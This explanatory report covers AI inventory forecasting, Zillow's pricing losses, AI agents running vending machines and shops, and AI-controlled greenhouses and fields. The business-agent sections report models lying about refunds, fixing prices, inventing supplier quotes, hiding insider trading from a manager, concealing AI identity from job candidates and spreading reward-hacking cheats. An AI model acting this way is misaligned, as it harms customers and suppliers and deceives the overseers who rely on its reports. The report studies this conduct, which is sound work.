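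The California chain Stater Bros. began replacing manual produce ordering with Afresh's software at all 169 of its stores in January 2025, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Stater Bros. Deploys AI Produce Ordering to Improve Inventory Management* (2025). Produce managers still place the orders with the software's help, but a cyberattack that stops the software would do more harm to stores that can no longer order by hand.

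Online retailers have gone further by training software to choose the order itself. Alibaba's system controls replenishment for every product on its Tmall shopping site, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning chooses a target stock level, known as the order-up-to level, and the system then subtracts the stock that Alibaba already has or has ordered. This design discourages obvious mistakes, such as a huge order for a product that already fills the warehouse, and makes the decisions easier for people to understand.

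Alibaba also avoids putting a price on missed sales, because it can't observe them directly. Instead, it measures the share of days that end with a product out of stock and the average time goods stay in the warehouse. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the system held less stock than its predecessor while keeping products equally available.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, tested a learned ordering system at JD.com, another Chinese online retailer, on 331 snack products for 30 days in September 2025. These products had about 30% lower storage costs and were in stock 2.29% more often than similar products that stayed on JD.com's existing software.

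But JD.com's managers had chosen which products to test, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared each group with its own results from a year earlier. Storage costs rose by 3.7% for the new system's products and by 22% for the others, so a large saving remained. The new system's advantage in availability shrank to 0.47%. The evidence for lower costs is therefore much stronger than the evidence for better availability, and the trial couldn't measure lost sales.

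In a separate simulation of a major JD.com promotion, the system ordered too cautiously because most of its training data came from ordinary days. It still reduced the cost of stockouts by 14.0% compared with the existing software. After the researchers trained it further on a small set of expert decisions, the reduction rose to 17.6%.

### When the pandemic changed what people bought

Retailers know the date of a promotion in advance, but they had very little warning before Covid-19 changed what people bought in early 2020. Many people stocked up on food and toilet paper, and when restaurants closed, supermarkets had to supply much of what people used to eat there. This was an extreme case of distribution shift for forecasting software.

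Both faults in the feedback loop made matters worse. Empty shelves meant that sales records understated what customers wanted, just when shops most needed to know. The bullwhip effect then exaggerated the orders that suppliers received. Suppose that demand at the shop with the five-day average doubles from 100 to 200 for a week and then returns to 100, and that the shop can see all of this demand. The shop orders 240 units a day for five days and 200 a day for the next two. It then orders only 60 a day for five days, a drop of three-quarters from the peak, although demand has fallen by only half.

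The unusual sales could also distort later forecasts. Software that bases its forecast for each March on sales from the previous March would predict another rush in March 2021 unless someone adjusted the records or marked 2020 as an exception.

There is little public data on how forecasting software performed during these months. The Pacific Coast Collaborative says that stores using the AI systems in its trials kept up with the "dramatic peaks and valleys" better than human estimates would have, but it gives no figures. The claim is plausible, since software that updates every day can detect a change quickly. But a person who reads that restaurants are about to close can act before any change appears in the sales data.

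### Zillow's home-buying programme

The US property company Zillow made similar forecasts for much more expensive inventory. Its Zillow Offers programme bought homes, renovated them and resold them. To make a profit, it had to predict each home's resale price, often months in advance.

Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. In October, Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes and blamed a backlog of renovations, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). On 2 November, it announced that it would close its home-buying programme, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its staff.

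Zillow Group (2021) reduced the value of its homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home it had bought, because it had bought homes in one quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. The 7,000 homes it planned to sell were worth about $400,000 each, so an average error of around 8% was enough to cause the loss. Zillow expected to lose another $240–265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to finish buying.

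Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The number of homes Zillow chose to buy also contributed to the loss, but its accounts don't show how much came from poor forecasts and how much from buying homes faster than it could renovate and sell them. The two problems also made each other worse, because each delay forced Zillow to predict prices further ahead.

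Forecasting errors can be especially expensive when sellers are free to refuse an offer. Suppose two homes are each worth $400,000, but the software values one at $380,000 and the other at $420,000, so its average error is zero. If the company offers these amounts, the first owner will probably refuse and the second will accept, leaving the company with only the home it overvalued. This may have added to Zillow's losses, and checking the software's average error would not have revealed it.

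A grocer who orders too many strawberries finds out within days and can order fewer the next morning, but Zillow could buy thousands of homes before it had sold enough to know it was paying too much.

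## AI agents that run a whole business for profit

An AI agent that runs a whole business decides how much stock to buy, as replenishment software does, but it also finds and pays suppliers, sets prices and answers complaints, often for months. In simulations, the best agents now turn $500 into about $15,000 within a year, though some lie to suppliers. Most of the real businesses that agents have run so far have lost money.

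When one agent does all these jobs, a mistake in one can cause mistakes in the others. For example, an agent might forget that it paid $2 for a snack and sell it for $1.80. If the snack sells quickly, the agent might conclude that demand is strong and order more, losing 20 cents on each one it sells. A separate bookkeeper might have noticed the loss.

Suppliers can also overcharge the agent, and customers can invent reasons for a discount. A language model can't process months of emails at once, so the agent has to keep notes and reread them.

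### Vending-Bench

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, tested whether language models could run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2 and ordered goods from wholesalers by email. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

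The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, though its worst run ended with $476. One person who tried the task for five hours reached $844. GPT-4o averaged $335, less than it started with.

Most collapses began with a trivial misunderstanding. The agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. Checking again later would have solved the problem, but in one run Sonnet declared the business closed, treated the continuing $2 fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had kept its money, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 within one second.

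A lack of memory doesn't explain these failures. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it more memory.

### A harder test and higher scores

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. It is told it will be "judged solely on [its] bank account balance" at the end of the year.

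The table shows average final balances for some of the models tested by late September 2026.

| Anthropic model | Balance | OpenAI model | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

Each figure averages only five or six runs, so a gap of $1,000 or so may be luck. The long-term improvement is much clearer, with the record rising by about $822 a month. The leading models work steadily through the whole year and get good prices by negotiating or finding better suppliers. They still earn far less than the roughly $63,000 that the company once calculated a good strategy could earn.

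A stronger model doesn't always score higher. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th on a benchmark in which AI models run a vending machine for a year, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised the test, recalled details from the benchmark's paper and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

Other researchers have built similar tests for a supermarket, an online shop and a group of online stores that share a warehouse. *AutoVend* (2026), which covers vending machines at several sites, notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded. Some of the newer tests therefore trace gains and losses to individual actions.

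### Project Vend

In early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It chose the products, set the prices and took requests from staff, while people restocked the fridge. Anthropic reports that Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for harmful items, but that the shop lost money.

Claudius told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. Its largest loss came from metal cubes, which it priced without checking what they cost. It also gave staff a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers were staff. After an employee questioned this, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it resumed them within days.

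In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) says one of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. This led to higher prices and longer delivery estimates, but made both more realistic. The stock system also began to show what each item had cost, and payment links let Claudius collect money before placing an order.

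Adding an AI chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A third agent, which designed and sold custom merchandise, was more successful, probably because it had a clearly separate job.

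These changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Staff had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which would have improved the results even without the changes. People still checked every purchase and stepped in when the agents made bad decisions. For example, both Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 lb of onions for January, until an employee told them that US law has banned onion futures since 1958.

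Claudius did worse with customers determined to cheat it. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that when Anthropic lent Claudius to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

### Agent-run businesses in 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by an agent called Luna. Luna hired two full-time workers, although Andon Labs formally employed them and guaranteed their pay (Fortune, 2026). Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder.

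The shop has cost far more than the office fridge, with rent alone at $7,500 a month. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a September visit in which the visitor found no customers and rapid losses. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. If so, the publicity may be worth more to the company than the sales.

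Mona, an AI agent running a café in Stockholm, had similar trouble. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. Staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to an Andon Labs account quoted by Willison (2026). ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before a GPT model took over.

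In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, the newest models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon) each launched five real online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account and a website, but no human help.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
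|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, but 77 hours is very little time to find customers, and most new businesses run by people would probably have lost money too. Ranking the models by profit over such a short period also favours those that spend little. Astra came first without selling anything, and Fable came second despite finding nearly all the customers.

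### False quotes, unpaid refunds and price-fixing

A final balance doesn't show how an agent earned the money. In one Vending-Bench 2 run, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* also describes its behaviour in the Arena, a version in which several agents run machines at the same location. Opus agreed with a rival to sell bottled water for $3, although agreements between competitors to fix prices are illegal in most countries. It also raised the price of its Kit Kats by 75% when another machine ran out of them, as many shops would.

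Later models did not steadily become more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview also formed cartels and lied about refunds, while Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in another set of simulations, the later Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also told a supplier about a cheaper offer that did not exist.

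AI agents can quickly break agreements with each other. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a contest between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, which all bought drinks for $1.50. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

If three machines each sell 30 bottles a day at $2.15, with a profit of $0.65 per bottle, each makes 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. A machine that charges a cent less and wins all 90 sales makes 90 × $0.64 = $57.60, so each is tempted to undercut the others. Once the rivals match its price, they all make $19.20, slightly less than the original $19.50. In the simulation, Opus lost all its water sales overnight and then matched the price. Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus, but management never intervened in anything.

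Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechFeed. It ignored complaints that warranted refunds and offered rivals bulk discounts if they let it set their retail prices.

By September, three newer models did not collude in tests, but they were still dishonest with suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

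Price-fixing doesn't seem necessary for success. GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to collude and still finished ahead of Fable 5 in the Arena. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four Arena games without colluding.

### The insider-trading experiment

Concern about dishonest business agents predates these simulations. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio. It received messages that the company was struggling and needed better results. A colleague then told it about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had also been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

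GPT-4 bought the shares in about three-quarters of runs. In roughly nine out of ten of those, it gave its manager a false reason for the trade, such as market trends. When the manager asked directly, it usually denied having inside information. Nobody had told it to deceive. Reducing the pressure made the illegal trades less common. An explicit ban on insider trading reduced them much further but did not eliminate them.

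In 2025, Apollo researchers reused the scenario to test a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The model they tested, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, also concealed insider trading. Across this and other deception tests, the detector caught 95–99% of deceptive answers when set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models acting as agents sometimes assisted fraud in different scenarios.

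### Mistakes, bad objectives and deception

Some harmful actions by these agents were errors, some followed from what the owner had asked for, and others were attempts to mislead someone.

| What the agent did | Most likely explanation | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius gave customers a payment account that did not exist | Error | Have ordinary software supply the account details |
| Opus 5 ignored refund requests | An objective that counted only money | Subtract unpaid refunds from the score |
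| Fable 5 described a rival offer that did not exist | Deception | Compare its claims with the quotes it received |

Comparing an agent's statements with its own records can help separate errors from lies. Claudius lost money by giving out the false payment account and seems to have treated it as real. Fable 5's invented quote could have earned it a discount, and Andon Labs describes the quote as a lie told to gain an advantage in the negotiation.

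The categories overlap, because an objective that rewards only profit also gives an agent a reason to lie. If refusing a valid $2 refund adds $2 to the agent's score, subtracting $10 for each refusal removes the incentive to refuse. But the penalty also creates an incentive to hide complaints, so someone other than the agent has to count them.

### Are the agents only playing a role?

The agents in these simulations may have behaved as they did because they knew that nobody would get hurt. Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the results do not prove Opus 5 would act the same way in a live business. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among Anthropic's recent models in the company's own tests.

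This is a good reason not to treat the rates of misconduct as forecasts, but it doesn't make the behaviour harmless. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that an Andon Labs co-founder doubts that models can reliably tell a simulation from reality. An agent that mistakes a real customer for a simulated one could withhold a real refund. Fable 5 also described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but proposed it later in the same run.

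Real deployments provide some evidence of deception, though much less. While hiring for Andon Market, Luna chose not to tell some job candidates that it was an AI because it judged that disclosing this would make them less likely to accept, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*.

Most of the documented failures in real shops were errors or excessive generosity. That may be partly because Claudius ran on older models and had friendly customers. These shops also had no AI-run competitors nearby, so there was little opportunity for price-fixing. ZenML reports that Andon Labs now copies its real businesses into simulations to get more realistic tests without harming anyone.

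### Cheating that spreads between agents

If a business uses many agents that share records, one agent's misconduct can become an example for the rest. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault. It could also cheat, which the instructions forbade, by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

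When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When the team's shared record listed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of agents that saw it also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the effect varied widely when Vaid tried others. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But the same model made up price histories for its vending suppliers, so good behaviour in one kind of work doesn't guarantee it in another.

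Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The record had shown them a method that passed the test. Without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they were told in one sentence that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this.

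Cheating sometimes carried over to a second problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

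All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start or spread in a real business. But a similar situation could arise in one. If one purchasing agent invents a rival quote and the shared ledger records the discount as a success, other agents have a method to copy and a sign that the company approves.

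Warnings worked much better before the shared record marked a cheat as accepted. Without that mark, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A single warning from an honest agent cut that to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before a cheat is accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested that.

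## How AI decides what a crop gets in greenhouses and fields

A greenhouse earns nothing until the harvest, so an AI agent running one can't use its bank balance to track progress as an agent running a shop can. Software has nevertheless grown complete crops at a profit in Dutch competitions, with people doing the manual work. In open fields, AI systems have mostly given advice for people to carry out.

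### From sensors to heating pipes

Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands runs the best-documented tests, a series of contests called the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 contest, in which six compartments each held 600 small cherry tomato plants in pots. Sensors recorded air temperature, humidity, CO₂ and light every five minutes. A camera above the plants took an hourly picture with depth data, so software could estimate the crop's height. The software also received a seven-day weather forecast.

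Only three pots in each compartment had soil sensors. If a dripper clogged at any of the other 597, that plant could dry out without changing any moisture reading.

The software sent setpoints to an ordinary climate computer, which heated the pipes on the floor when the air temperature fell below the heating setpoint and opened the roof windows when it rose above the ventilation setpoint. The software could also dim the lamps, close screens, add CO₂ and choose how often each pot received 20 ml of water.

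These actions affect one another. Opening the roof to remove damp air also lets out heat and CO₂ that the grower has paid for. Lamps heat the greenhouse as well as light it, so MuGrow, the team that used the most artificial light, needed little heating.

Many controllers therefore rely on a model of the greenhouse and the crop. The climate part adds up the heat from the sun, pipes and lamps and subtracts what escapes through the glass and windows. The crop part estimates how much the plants will grow in the resulting light, temperature and CO₂, and how much of that growth will go into fruit. The crop part is harder to get right, because varieties differ and no simulation fully captures how a plant develops.

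### Planning ahead and practising in advance

A thermostat reacts to the current temperature. Model predictive control uses a model to compare plans for the coming hours or days. It carries out the first step of the best plan, measures the result and then plans again. In symbols, it chooses the actions *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ that maximise

Σₖ [G(xₖ, uₖ) − C(uₖ)], where xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ).

Here *x* is the state of the greenhouse and crop, *d* is the weather forecast and *f* is the model that predicts the next state. *G* is the value of the growth in each step, and *C* is the cost of the action.

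Planning when to run the lamps could save money in the 2024 contest. At full power the lamps used 62.5 watts per square metre. Electricity cost €0.30 per kWh on weekdays between 7:00 and 23:00 and €0.20 at other times, so an hour of full light cost about 1.9 cents per square metre at the higher price and 1.25 cents at the lower. Moving four hours of light to the cheaper period would save 2.5 cents per square metre a day, a large amount when daily profits ranged from 4 to 34 cents per square metre. A predictive controller can also leave the lamps off when sun is forecast. If it stays cloudy, the controller can replan and add light later, usually at a higher cost.

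Reinforcement learning does most of its calculation before planting, while the controller practises in simulation. The controller's usual objective is the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗrₜ,

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

This weighting can cause trouble with slow crops. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 20,160 decisions in 70 days. With γ = 0.999, a reward one day away keeps 75% of its value, but a reward at harvest, 70 days away, keeps less than two billionths. Designers can set γ closer to 1, use longer steps or reward estimated growth before harvest. The last option depends heavily on how growth is estimated. If the estimate counts leaves, the controller may learn to produce a bushy plant with few tomatoes.

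The contest can't show which method works better, because the teams did not have to reveal how their algorithms worked. Both methods perform worse when the model is wrong. HortiDaily's *All-or-nothing strategy pays of in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* reports that Tomatonuts, the team with the lowest profit, acknowledged a large difference between its simulations and the real greenhouse.

### What counts as profit

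A typical objective for a greenhouse controller is

net profit = yield × price − energy − CO₂ − water − labour.

The 2024 contest measured profit per day, to reward algorithms that freed the greenhouse sooner for the next crop:

daily profit per m² = (gains per pot − costs per pot) × pots per m² / days of growth.

The gains were the sale price of a potted plant minus €0.75 for the young plant, pot and soil. The costs covered equipment, electricity, heating, CO₂ and a charge for changing the spacing of the pots, which was a rough allowance for labour or robots. The formula treated water as free and left out harvesting, transport, insurance and swings in energy prices.

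The contest's score also left out the plants' appearance. Growers sell this variety as a decorative pot plant, so its market value depends largely on how it looks. The organisers had no clear way to measure that, so they set the price by the weight and quality of the ripe fruit. The winning algorithm packed the plants so tightly that they stretched towards the light and became tangled. In several compartments the lower leaves turned yellow, and many plants grew top-heavy. None of this reduced the score, but it would have worried a grower selling decorative plants. The contest's formula is much closer to the business of a grower who sells only the tomatoes.

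### Four contests

The first contest, in 2018, used cucumbers. Maree and colleagues write that it showed algorithms could outperform experienced growers, though a participant later recalled that the system had needed a lot of human attention.

In 2020, the teams grew cherry tomatoes for six months. HortiDaily's *AI growing team outperforms human growers in autonomous growing challenge* reports that every AI team made a higher net profit than the commercial growers in the comparison compartment. Total production was similar, and the commercial growers used the most resources. Net profit counted for half of the score and sustainability for a fifth.

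The winners, AuTomatoes, divided the work into separate tasks and chose a suitable method for each, instead of building a single system to imitate a grower. The judges also praised their analysis of what could fail.

The 2020 result is strong evidence that AI can help with growing. But the teams included horticultural experts as well as programmers, and people on site still tied up and harvested the plants. The growers also had only one compartment, so a local problem there could have affected the comparison with every team.

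In the 2022 contest, teams grew two lettuce crops in a row, so they could correct mistakes after the first. In 2024 they had one attempt at dwarf tomatoes, a crop with little existing data. The comparison compartment that year also ran on an algorithm, written by Wageningen's researchers, so the contest couldn't show whether software beats human growers. It was a better test of autonomy, though, because the teams had no access to their software from 15 September until harvest. Staff had transplanted the seedlings on 3 September.

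### Why the densest crop won

All six algorithms made a profit in 2024.

| Algorithm | Pots per m² | Gains per pot | Costs per pot | Days | Profit per m² per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAS | 39.7 | €1.05 | €0.44 | 70 | €0.34 |
| MuGrow | 33.1 | €1.11 | €0.74 | 70 | €0.18 |
| Trigger | 33.4 | €1.05 | €0.73 | 80 | €0.13 |
| Reference (Wageningen) | 25.3 | €1.05 | €0.67 | 74 | €0.13 |
| AgriFusion | 25.0 | €1.09 | €0.72 | 78 | €0.12 |
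| Tomatonuts | 23.0 | €1.05 | €0.91 | 80 | €0.04 |

IDEAS, a team from Zhejiang University in China, won mainly by keeping more pots in the same space. Its costs were about 39.7 × €0.44 ≈ €17.50 per square metre. With the same costs per square metre, the same gains per pot and only 25 pots, its daily profit would have been

(25 × €1.05 − €17.50)/70 ≈ €0.13,

or about the same as Wageningen's.

The yields were also high. If IDEAS had repeated its result all year, it would have produced 45 kg per square metre, compared with about 30 kg for ordinary cherry tomatoes in well-lit modern greenhouses. But this estimate is based on a single autumn crop and leaves out the time needed to clear and refill the greenhouse. Maree and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to the dense growing system, which a human grower could copy.

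AgriFusion had limited its density to 25 pots because it feared pests. Its captain later said the team would have chosen a higher density if it had known how well the pest controls worked. That conclusion may be too confident, because although crowded plants avoided a serious outbreak that autumn, one crop isn't enough to tell how often they would.

AgriFusion finished second in the official ranking, which differed from the table because teams could also earn points for good decisions about biological pest control and lose points for manual interventions.

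### Why the harvest came late

All six crops stayed in the greenhouse too long. Maree and colleagues calculated that the most profitable harvest date was 5 to 11 days before the actual harvest, depending on the compartment, and HortiDaily reports an average delay of a week. IDEAS would have made 17% more profit by harvesting on the best date, and MuGrow 50% more.

The payment rules encouraged caution because the whole crop was worthless if less than a third of the fruit was red. An IDEAS pot sold for €1.80 before the €0.75 deduction, while another day in the greenhouse cost about 1.5 cents per pot (€1.05/70), including running costs and the delay to the next crop. Waiting a day was therefore worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a worthless crop by more than about 0.8 percentage points (0.015/1.80).

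But caution alone can't justify such long delays unless the software's estimates of ripeness were very uncertain. At harvest, at least three-quarters of the fruit was red, and some fruit had already fallen off. The pots held 219 to 283 g of ripe tomatoes on average, although the price stopped rising at 150 g.

The likely explanation is that the algorithms had too little information about the crop. The camera looked down through dense leaves that hid the lower tomatoes, and a tomato plant's weight doesn't show how ripe its fruit is. Team Trigger's vision software also had trouble with different shades of red, so the team manually moved its harvest date forward. Tomatonuts did the same because it feared damage from whiteflies, although Wageningen's experts thought there were too few to be a risk. Without that change, its crop would have stayed in the greenhouse for about 90 days.

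### Other faults in the greenhouse

The most dangerous failure involved Trigger's irrigation. The team weighed some of the pots to decide when to water, and staff had instructions to change the number of pots on the scale as the spacing changed. The algorithm went wrong and stopped watering completely, and people had to override it to save the crop. A wrong pot count could easily cause this. If the software is set for three pots and the scale holds four, it may treat the extra weight as water and register the soil as very wet.

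Otherwise the software was reliable and ran for more than two months without crashing. Some algorithms sent setpoints for several days in advance, so the climate computer still had instructions if the connection was lost.

Safety limits sometimes reduced efficiency. HortiDaily reports that MuGrow restricted its lighting algorithm to prevent errors, which made it use light even when other signals showed the plants didn't need it. MuGrow's crop produced about a third less fruit per unit of light than IDEAS's.

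Extra sensors were less useful than the teams had hoped. One camera measured the faint glow that leaves give off during photosynthesis, which can reveal stress. But the reading did not always show whether the plant needed water, shade or something else, so the controller had no obvious action to take.

Staff still inspected the crop, moved the pots, maintained the equipment and looked for pests. Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025) says no commercial grower had yet automated a whole growing cycle, although some had automated parts of it, such as temperature control. The university scheduled a fifth contest for 2026, according to its *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* page.

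### A tomato plant in Claude's care

The contest's algorithms were built specifically for greenhouses, unlike Claude, the general-purpose model that managed the unsupervised tomato plant. The developer Martin DeVido ran that experiment in a closed dome in Boise, Idaho, between November 2025 and March 2026. Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it* reports that DeVido plants the seedlings and the system waters them based on soil moisture, leaf temperature and camera images.

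The system collected new readings every 15 to 30 minutes, according to Vedhathiri's *AI Kept a Tomato Plant Alive Without Human Support*. Over 100 days, the full record would have become far too long for the model to process. *CLAUDE + SOL*, d33v33d0's retrospective on the project, explains that the software therefore kept only a short summary of each cycle and deleted the rest. Claude wrote the summary, which covered what it had observed and done, at the end of the cycle using a "sleep" tool that also let it choose when to wake.

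This kept the record manageable, but a summary could leave out something important. If Claude noted that it had watered the plant but not that the pump had run slowly, the next cycle would start without that warning. At 50 words each, summaries of 4,800 cycles would total 240,000 words, so a long run may need to condense the summaries too.

Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026) mentions a crash on day 30, presumably the 14-hour microcontroller failure, and a "guardian daemon", a background program for recovering safely from failures. Such a program can't replace a broken pump, but it can restart crashed software without waiting for the language model. This is useful because the model can't water a plant through an unresponsive controller.

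*Sol, the tomato grown by an AI* reports that the plant survived and produced six to eight ripe tomatoes. This shows that a language model can manage a plant for 100 days, but it is very little evidence of how often one would succeed. A system that killed 19 out of 20 plants would still have a 5% chance of keeping a single plant alive. Ten surviving plants in separate domes would have been stronger evidence, because a system with a success rate below about 74% would have less than a 5% chance of that result (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

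The experiment also had no comparison plant. A lamp on a timer and a pump that responds to dry soil might have done just as well at far lower cost. Running both side by side would show what the language model adds, especially if the test included problems a timer can't handle, such as a failing sensor.

### ChatGPT in a Nebraska cornfield

A field offers much less control than a dome because nobody can set the temperature or stop the rain. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln tested ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, in a farm-management competition called Testing Ag Performance Solutions (TAPS). *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (Walters, 2026) reports that the AI-managed plot finished in the top third for yield and produced significantly more than the average farmer-managed plot.

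ChatGPT's other results were weaker. It used irrigation water less efficiently than average and was not the most profitable. Poor grain sales lowered its returns, but people made the sales decisions. Researchers also adjusted some of its recommendations, so the yield partly reflects their judgement. The system performed poorly when it lacked current weather forecasts, irrigation costs or information on differences within the field.

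TAPS's *Farm Management Competitions Report* describes a 2024 irrigated corn contest in which teams chose their seed, fertiliser, irrigation, insurance and grain sales. University staff did the physical work for every team, applying its choices to three small, randomly placed plots, and calculated its profit as if it had farmed 3,000 acres. This design makes the comparison fairer, because a team can't win just by having better soil or newer machinery.

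The 2024 results also show why yield is a poor measure of success on its own. A control plot with no irrigation and almost no added nitrogen still produced 207 bushels an acre, about 79% of the contest average of 262. Two of the better-yielding teams had very different costs:

| | Farm 24 | Farm 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen per acre | 320 lb | 110 lb |
| Irrigation | 14.7 inches | 7.8 inches |
| Yield per acre | 280 bushels | 285 bushels |
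| Profit per acre | −$47 | $134 |

Farm 24 had the fourth-highest yield of the competing teams and still lost money. A system that optimized only for yield would have scored this as a success. However, the team with the highest yield also made the largest profit, $178 an acre.

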